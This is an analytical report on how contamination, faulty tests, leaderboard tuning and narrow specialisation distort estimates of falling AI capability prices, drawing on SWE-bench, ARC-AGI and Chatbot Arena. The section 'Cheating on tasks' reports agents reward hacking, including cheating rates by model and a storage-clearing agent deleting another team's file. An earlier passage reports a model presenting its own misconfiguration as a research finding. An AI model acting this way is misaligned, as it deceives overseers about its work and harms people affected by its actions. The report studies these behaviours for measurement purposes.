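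Software that looks for traces of test questions inside a model cannot yet establish whether the model was trained on them either. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried one such detector on OLMo 2, a model whose training sources are known. The detector gave the highest contamination scores to text from the main training data and the lowest to benchmarks used only for testing, but the groups' scores overlapped too much to certify any single benchmark as clean.

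These results make it doubtful that contamination could explain 57% of the measured progress in Zhu's index. Contamination inflates some models' scores a lot and others' negligibly, and most of the drops on GSM1k were well below ten points. A smaller upward bias is more likely, especially in series where a single cheap model sets the price.

### A steep fall on hidden tasks

WeirdML provides evidence that prices can fall very fast without much contamination. In one of its tasks, a model must write a program that recognises a shape from 512 points, many of which are noise. In each run, the model submits five programs and sees how accurate each was before writing the next, and only its best result counts. The score is the average of several runs on each task.

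*WeirdML* reports that the cost of reaching a given score on these tasks halved roughly every two months over about two years to August 2025. Six halvings a year reduce the cost by a factor of 64, a log rate of 4.16. This is the cost of whole tasks, so it includes reasoning tokens. Different ways of fitting the line give halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months, or reductions of about 150x to 33x a year.

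This is close to the median of 50x that Epoch AI found in 2025 on well-known public tests. If leaked questions were the main reason for such fast declines, a benchmark with mostly hidden tasks should show a much slower decline. Developers could still have improved models specifically at this kind of programming, but that would be a real gain in the ability the benchmark measures.

The estimate also follows the cheapest model at each score, so it is open to the same selection error as Epoch AI's series. It applies prices from the summer of 2025 to the models' release dates, but companies that host open-weight models may have charged more at first. In that case, prices fell later than the series shows.

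### The average model and the cheapest model

Zhu's 1.7x a year and the 13x that Epoch AI reported in 2026 can both be right, because they measure different prices. Zhu's index estimates how the price of a given capability changed across all the models on sale, and it gives every listing the same weight, including old models that few people would still choose. The threshold method uses only the cheapest model that qualifies.

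Suppose ten equally capable models each cost $1, and an eleventh arrives at 10 cents. The threshold price falls tenfold, but the average log price in a hedonic index falls by 2.30 / 11, or 0.21, which is a factor of only 1.2. The MIT study found a similar contrast among open-weight models, whose prices fell much faster on the cost frontier than across the whole sample.

The two figures also differ in units and dates. Zhu's main figure is a price per token, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens, and it covers only the 18 months to July 2026. Epoch AI's figure is a cost per question, based on three years of direct measurements.

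A contaminated model also affects the two methods differently. If the eleventh model in the example had reached its score only by memorising answers, removing it would eliminate the whole tenfold fall in the threshold price but change the hedonic index by 0.21. A few contaminated models therefore do little harm to a hedonic index, and benchmarks that distort the distances between whole generations of models are a greater problem for it.

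The threshold price is usually the relevant one for questions about proliferation, because someone who wants a capability can ignore the ten expensive models and buy the cheap one, provided it also works outside the test.

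## SWE-bench Verified: passing a coding test against doing the job

Software engineering offers some of the best evidence on whether a model that passes a test also works outside it, because experienced programmers have reviewed code that had already passed SWE-bench Verified. The MIT group's price trend for this test was too uncertain to establish that the price had fallen.

### How a bug becomes a test

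Each task starts from a problem that somebody reported and a programmer later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Automated tests then grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and should keep passing, which helps check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

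The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Some of its tests rejected correct fixes and many of its problem descriptions were vague, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each one, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted a more reliable version because the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, treated the ability to do software engineering unaided as a key part of one of its risk levels. The tasks came from real work and a computer could grade them, and other developers soon reported scores on the benchmark when they released new models.

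### Why OpenAI stopped using it

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%).

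In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. For one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description, so a working patch that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug, while the tests cover three.

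Those 82 tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty, even if the 362 tasks that nobody re-examined have no faults. Epoch AI had earlier put the share at 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% could have gained only about 3 more percentage points.

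However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which add 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-task test. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly specify. In its working notes, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django, the project the task came from, had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model can therefore pass a task by using memorized information about later changes to the project.

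OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the problem description, for some tasks. OpenAI gave examples but didn't report how often each model did this. The examples show that all three had seen test material, but not whether cheaper models had seen more of it, which determines the bias in a price trend.

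Strict tests keep able models below the threshold, which makes the price of a capability level look too high, whereas remembered answers make it look too low. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and stopped reporting them.

### The successor had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate group of human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

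The engineers judged that for 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault made the task too easy, because the tests checked too little and an incomplete fix could pass. The main fault in another 24.7% should make passing harder. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best models reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of them. They may have guessed what the tests checked, followed the project's conventions or remembered the fix.

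The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the commit histories included in the test. These histories record past changes to each project's code.

### What maintainers would accept

Even a fair test checks only what a patch does when it runs. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. In a March 2026 study, METR measured how much this matters by asking four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches written by five models. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and 265 of them had passed the automated tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model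 had written each patch.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100% means maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human ones. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the model patches that passed the tests. The share of tasks on which a model satisfied the maintainers was on average 24 percentage points lower than its test score, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

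The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem, and the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, compared with 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Two models with almost the same score can therefore produce different amounts of usable work.

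METR also found that maintainers' approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. It regards this as weak evidence, since the standard error is 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn approval rose faster than test scores.

Even if the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer approval rate did widen, maintainers may not have been accepting a smaller share of passing patches. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of tasks passed rose from 30 (about 32%) to 63 (66%) out of 95. If maintainers had accepted half of the passing patches from each model, their approval rate would have risen from 16% to 33% of all tasks, and the gap would still have doubled from 16 to 33 percentage points. The share of passing patches that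 maintainers accept is what matters for a price trend, and METR's data do not show it falling.

The study probably understates what these models could contribute in practice. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises, and METR expects better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the figure of one half may not hold for models from late 2026. The figure may also overstate how well the models do on larger jobs, because the original fixes in this sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR review of 18 tasks.

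### The cost of an accepted patch

Suppose each attempt costs c, a share p of attempts pass the tests and maintainers accept a share a of those. The user throws away patches that fail, pays a reviewer r to read each one that passes, and starts again after a rejection. On average it takes 1/a passing patches to get one accepted, so

cost per accepted patch = (c / p + r) / a.

In the example below, a model costs $3 per attempt, and a year later a new one costs $0.30. Both pass the tests 60% of the time. A review takes 20 minutes, which costs $20 at $60 an hour.

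| | Earlier model | Later model, same acceptance rate | Later model, lower acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $3.00 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Cost per passing patch | $5.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Share of passing patches accepted | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Cost per accepted patch, without review | $10 | $1 | $2 |
| Cost per accepted patch, with review | $50 | $41 | $82 |

A constant acceptance rate of 50% doubles the price in both years. The price still falls tenfold, so an analyst who looked only at test results would have the level wrong and the trend right. If the cheaper model's patches are accepted half as often, the price falls only fivefold. In log rates,

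rate for accepted patches = rate for passing patches + ln(a₁ / a₀),

where a₀ and a₁ are the acceptance rates at the start and end of the year. Here that is 2.30 − 0.69, or 1.61.

The acceptance rate would have to halve again every year to keep the trend that low. If it drops only once, for instance when small models first reach the threshold, the trend recovers after a delay. When prices fall tenfold a year, a price that is twice as high reaches any given level about three and a half months later.

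Human review changes the result much more. If the acceptance rate is unchanged, the cost of an accepted patch falls only from $50 to $41, because almost all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. With the lower acceptance rate, it rises to $82, even though the model is ten times cheaper. A business in this position would spend less per accepted patch by using the more expensive model. Letting the model revise rejected patches would reduce the cost, as would any automatic check that catches bad patches before a person reads them.

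The right acceptance rate depends on who is using the model. An attacker has no reason to care whether code follows a project's style, and can often check whether it works by running it. Rejections over code quality therefore don't count for an attacker, and review may cost very little. But a patch that doesn't work is useless to an attacker too, so the attacker's price probably lies between the cost of a patch that passes the tests and the cost of one that a maintainer would accept.

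### Tests built from paid and everyday work

Some newer tests measure directly whether a client or employer would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. According to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. In a later round, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. HumanProgress, a website that reposted the results, lists the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, at 4.17%.

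On the logit scale that the MIT group used, going from 2.5% to 15.8% is as large a gain as going from 50% to 88%. Part of that gain came from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, so the models alone improved by less. The results also include very little price history. Only Fable 5 among these models reaches 10% of projects, for example, so there is no second price at that level to compare with its own.

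OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of occupations. Professionals write its tasks privately, which reduces the risk of contamination, and trained reviewers judge the results as a whole. OpenAI describes this approach as expensive but increasingly necessary. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval picks fields by their share of the economy, even though many everyday tasks no longer need the strongest models. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect those models to matter most, including chip design, biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall on this test in November 2026, but they judged it poor at software engineering, so its overall rank would be a bad basis for pricing an accepted patch.

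In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, applying the standard of an ordinary employer. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Epoch AI counts a task as ready to automate only if a model meets 100% of its requirements.

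The failures would have been damaging for anyone who missed them. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's charts to work from and still produced one too cluttered to use. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard either. A price series would therefore have no price for meeting the employee standard on these tasks in November 2026, however low the models' prices per token were.

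This standard is very strict and can hide rapid progress. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% it completes 35% of tasks, at 95% it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why repeated failure is poor evidence that success is far away. Hong and colleagues also warn that the remaining requirements may be harder, so meeting 65% of them does not mean that two-thirds of the work is done.

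Epoch AI's choice of tasks adds to this effect. It removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Models will keep failing a test that drops tasks once they can do them. Recording the date and cost at which each task was dropped would be safer for forecasting.

### Cheating on tasks

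An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often this happens. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios of ordinary tasks and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. It keeps the scenarios private, so models are unlikely to have trained on them.

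| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Gray Swan repeated each scenario variant five times and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the table may therefore be chance, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is not. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

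Cheating rates differ widely among cheap models, which is a reason not to apply one discount to all of them. GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than Astra and cheats about as rarely, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, has the highest rate of all. The open-weight models, which matter most for uncontrolled spread, also have high rates. If one of these models sets the lowest price in a series, an analyst has good reason to read its runs before accepting that price.

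The rates do not measure what share of a model's passes on SWE-bench Verified, or on any other benchmark, came from cheating. They count runs, not passes, in scenarios that Gray Swan wrote. They also cover conduct that need not raise a score. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round 33% of them cheated, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

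To correct a price, an analyst needs h, the share of passes that involved cheating. The cost of an honest pass is then

c / (p(1 − h)).

If h were as high as 62.8%, a pass without cheating would cost 2.7 times the benchmark figure. Prices falling 13-fold a year would drop by that factor in less than five months. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured passes directly on a cybersecurity test and found that excluding cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

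Cheating distorts the measured price more when it determines whether a model qualifies. Suppose the threshold is 70% and a cheap model passes 75% of tasks, but cheats on a fifth of those passes. Without the cheating it scores 60%, so it should not be in the series. The correct price is that of the cheapest model that reaches 70% without cheating, which might be slightly higher or ten times as high.

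## ARC-AGI and Chatbot Arena: systems tuned to a leaderboard

A system can earn its benchmark score without cheating and still perform poorly on most other tasks. Two public leaderboards show how this affects measured prices. ARC-AGI ranks systems on visual puzzles and lists each system's cost per puzzle. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by users' votes, and Epoch AI used those ratings in the 2025 estimate.

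### The puzzles and their price tags

An ARC-AGI puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no partial credit. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one, and that none requires language or specialised knowledge.

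François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. It publishes one set of puzzles for training and another 400 that developers can use to check their progress. For official scores on ARC-AGI-1, it uses 100 "semi-private" puzzles. It sends these to commercial models under agreements that the developers will not keep them. It uses a separate, fully private set to decide its contests. ARC Prize accepts that the semi-private puzzles may leak over time, and watches for this by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets.

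The foundation also reports a cost per puzzle, based on retail token prices and the number of tokens each model used. It runs each test once and normally spends at most $10,000 per test.

### What a score of 75% has cost

In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained partly on the public training puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% when it sampled six answers per puzzle, at about $27 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples per puzzle it scored 87.5%, at $4,560 a puzzle. A person would do the same work for about $5 a puzzle.

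General models have since reached similar scores for far less money. The table combines ARC Prize's results with later ones from its leaderboard, collected in *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Date of result | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
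| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | by February 2026 | 96% | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |

The price of scoring 75% fell from $27 to 49 cents in 11 months, or about 80x a year. But the starting price is partly a guess. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to use another model's token price, and it has changed which model it uses twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for the run on the 400 public puzzles, which works out to $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high, and in December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million.

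| Token price assumed | Cost per puzzle at 75.7% | Yearly fall to Gemini 3 Pro's 49 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $60 per million (December 2024) | $20 | 58x |
| $600 per million (March 2025) | $201 | 730x |
| $80 per million (December 2025) | $27 | 80x |

Every row has the same run, score and later model. An analyst who used the price listed in autumn 2025 would have found a rate nine times as high as the rate found by an analyst who used the price listed at the end of the year.

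The strict definition of the price of a capability level counts only models on sale, so a score of 75% had no price in December 2024. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* called it, at medium effort, the strongest public model ARC Prize had tested. Its score was about double the 30% where comparable systems clustered, but still well short of 75%.

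The most widely repeated figure uses the more expensive run of the o3 preview, which cost $4,560 a puzzle. When GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, ARC Prize announced an efficiency gain of about 390-fold in one year, in a post that Willison quoted. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the gain to about 2,400-fold over roughly 14 months. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the 390-fold fall in cost to running fewer attempts in parallel, and the token counts support this. Each sample from the o3 preview used about 56,000 tokens, which cost $4.45 at the latest assumed price, and 1,024 samples at that price account for the $4,560.

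ARC Prize tested only two sample counts, at OpenAI's direction, and nobody looked for the smallest number that would reach 87.5%. If 100 samples had been enough, the starting price would have been $445 and the fall would have been 38-fold. Record scores often come from runs where nobody was trying to save money, so the cost of such a run is an upper limit on the price of that level at the time, and starting a trend from it makes the fall look too steep.

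### Tiny models that solve only these puzzles

The models discussed so far can also write code or answer questions. Other developers have built systems that can only solve ARC-style puzzles, and some of them are extremely small. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient, has 27 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as Phi 4. Sapient reported in June 2025 that HRM solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

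ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an independent check in which HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles, at $1.48 per puzzle. That was nine points below its score on the public puzzles, which are easier. The foundation considered the drop high but not a sign that the model had overfitted to the public puzzles.

The foundation then changed parts of the system to find out where the score came from. Replacing Sapient's brain-inspired design with a same-sized transformer, the standard design for language models, lowered the score by only about five points. HRM also learns from the example pairs of the puzzles it will later have to solve, along with 560 other puzzles. When the foundation removed the other 560, HRM still scored 31% on the public set, down from 41%.

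Training on the example pairs is not contamination, because they are part of each question and the answers stay hidden. But HRM doesn't read the examples when it solves a puzzle. It receives the new grid and an identification code, and it must have learned in training which rule belongs to that code. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is smaller still, at 7 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1, while ARC Prize's replication, *trm arc prize verification*, scored 40%, at $1.76 a puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined the replicated model and found that it depended on codes in the same way, solving nothing when the right code was replaced with a blank or random one. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured copies, added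 almost 11 percentage points to its accuracy.

Such small models are expensive per puzzle because they have to train first. ARC Prize's replication took 20 to 30 hours on eight H100 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that is $480 to $720, or $1.20 to $1.80 for each of the 400 public puzzles, so training probably accounts for most of the $1.76. Some of this training can be done in advance. McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) started from a TRM already trained on public puzzles and adapted it to new ones within a contest's computing limits, though the adapted model solved only 6.67% of the harder semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

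The general model Grok 4 Fast scored 48.5% at 3.1 cents a puzzle, less than a fiftieth of TRM's cost, so HRM and TRM had no effect on the lowest price by late 2025.

A later specialised system does affect it. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model from the company Pathway. The model takes each new puzzle's example pairs as input, so it needs no retraining. It solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at 0.07 cents each. The nearest general model in the paper's comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, scored 34.2% at 4 cents, or 0.8 cents after OpenAI cut its price by 80% in July 2026.

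Suppose the cheapest general model at the 29.5% level was Grok 4 Fast in November 2025 and Luna in August 2026. The price trend at that level then depends on whether we also count specialised systems.

| Systems included | Lowest price, November 2025 | Lowest price, August 2026 | Reduction factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models only | 3.1 cents | 0.8 cents | about 7x |
| General and specialised | 3.1 cents | 0.07 cents | about 200x |

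The 200x figure also mixes different measurements. BDH-CQ's price is the cost of renting hardware, while Luna's is a retail price that includes a margin. BDH-CQ's score comes from the public puzzles. If BDH-CQ lost nine points on the semi-private set, as HRM did, it would score about 20% and drop out of the series. Auditors from two other institutions reproduced the public score without access to the model's weights, but they are co-authors of the paper.

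ARC Prize's rules keep most such systems out of its main ranking. A commercial model generally qualifies only if it is sold through a service with over $10 million in monthly revenue, because the foundation expects a product with many customers to be less narrowly fitted to one test. Most other systems go on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers usually report their own scores. An analyst who takes prices from the main ranking therefore excludes most specialised systems, perhaps without noticing.

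### General models that know the format

General models can also adapt to a puzzle format without being built for it. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize (2025) noticed that the model's working notes referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those are the correct ARC colour codes, but the test gives models only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

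This doesn't mean Gemini had seen the hidden answers. The public and hidden puzzles resemble each other, so a model that has trained on enough public ones may do better on the hidden ones than its general reasoning would allow. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or design, but do not know how much it helps. Keeping questions secret protects against memorised answers, but less so against practice on similar questions.

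The effect on the price trend is also uncertain. The o3 preview, which set the 75% and 87.5% levels, had trained on ARC puzzles too and may have gained as much as later models did.

### Prices on the newer versions

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format, but its puzzles take more steps of reasoning to solve. By the end of that year, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. The company Poetiq wrote software that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised its score to 54% and its cost to $31 a puzzle. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle, so the price of scoring at least 54% had more than halved in about three months.

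Specialisation lowered prices here too. The winner of the foundation's 2025 contest, a purpose-built system called NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. The cheapest general model that scored above 24% cost four times as much per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games in 2026. A model has to work out the goal and rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The new format was too hard for models from that spring, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7%, at a total cost of $26,098.

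Astra's results also show how much the price of a capability level depends on the software around a model. The 62.7% score came from a standard set-up in which the model can keep only its own written notes between moves. In a second set-up, which preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

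Reducing reasoning effort didn't save money in the standard set-up either. With no reasoning, Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791, almost twice the cost of the run that scored 62.7%. The setting with the most reasoning was therefore the cheapest way to score at least 35%.

Independent developers report much lower costs with software written for this kind of game. In July 2026, Sergey Rodionov's entry on the community leaderboard scored 99.0% on the public games for $400. That is $16 for each of the 25 public games, close to the roughly $13 per attempted game that ARC Prize paid its human testers. The public and semi-private games are different sets, so the $400 is not directly comparable with Astra's cost.

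### How votes become ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo system in chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400)).

On Chatbot Arena, two models with equal ratings have even odds of winning, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time. The public submits new questions, so a model cannot memorise the answers. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may still fit their models to the topics and formats popular with the site's visitors.

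Meta did this openly in April 2025. In its launch announcement for the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, it claimed a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost and cited an Arena rating of 1417, then the second highest. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation and did not release. LMArena, which runs the site, updated its policies and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version of Maverick later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

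This is worse for a price series than an inflated score, because an analyst who paired the 1417 rating with the price of the released Maverick would have combined one model's score with another model's price.

### Private testing and the best of ten

Later that month Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), reported that the Arena let a small group of companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They named Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries, and counted 27 private versions from Meta before the Llama 4 launch. In their simulation, testing ten versions and keeping the best raised the top score by about 100 points. They also entered their own models in the Arena and found that submitting several versions helped even when they were identical or nearly so.

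LMArena disputed the findings and said the simulation was flawed. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024 and was open to any developer, and that such tests help companies find the version people like best.

If a company submitted ten identical models and each received 1,000 votes, the best would gain about 17 points on average by luck. With 3,000 votes each, the gain would be about 10 points. These rough estimates assume evenly matched opponents, in which case the standard error of a rating after n votes is about 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

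A gain of 100 points would need a spread of about 65 points between versions, far more than chance votes would produce, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the answers. If the company released the same version it tested, new votes after release would remove only the part due to luck. Whether the rest reflects ability depends on why voters preferred that version. A company that keeps whichever of ten versions voters like best is optimising for the Arena, even if it trained none of them for that purpose.

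These amounts are large compared with the gaps between Arena thresholds in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis. Two neighbouring thresholds, 1186 and 1256, are 70 points apart. Suppose the cheapest model with a true rating of 1256 costs $1 per million tokens, and a company picks the most popular of ten versions of a 10-cent model whose typical rating is 1190. A gain of 17 points would leave the 10-cent model below 1256, but a gain of 70 would take it past that threshold and cut the measured price tenfold, without any change in what the typical version can do.

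As with contamination, selection on the Arena makes the measured price fall too fast only if the later, cheaper models gained more from it than the models that set the levels. This may have happened, since Google's models set many of the record low prices in the 2025 analysis, while the levels came mostly from OpenAI's. The fitted rates for GPT-4's level and above were also much faster on the Arena than on MMLU. But GPQA Diamond, which has no private voting, gave a rate similar to the Arena's for GPT-4o's level once Phi 4 was excluded. So selection on the Arena is not needed to explain the fast rates, although it may have added to them.

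### Checking a cheap model on other tests

Narrow optimisation leaves a trace that an analyst can look for, because a model that is cheap for its level on one benchmark will not be cheap at the matching level on others. The reference model that set the level makes the match. Let its scores be a on benchmark A and b on a different benchmark B, and define

N = (lowest price of a model scoring at least a on A and at least b on B) / (lowest price of a model scoring at least a on A),

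with both prices measured on the tasks of benchmark A. If N is 1, the model that sets the price on A also reaches the reference model's level on B. If N is 10, a buyer who needs both abilities has to pay ten times the published price.

For a score of 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1, N is about 11 if benchmark B is any language test. BDH-CQ can't take a language test, so the price goes back to Luna's 0.8 cents. That factor of 11 accounts for the whole difference between the 7x and 200x trends.

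A newer version of the same test is a poor choice for benchmark B, as scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI show. The last column gives each drop on the logit scale, which makes drops from high and low scores easier to compare.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fall in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 31% | 1.9 |
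| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 2.1 |
| TRM | 40% | 6.2% | 2.3 |
| HRM | 32% | 2% | 3.1 |

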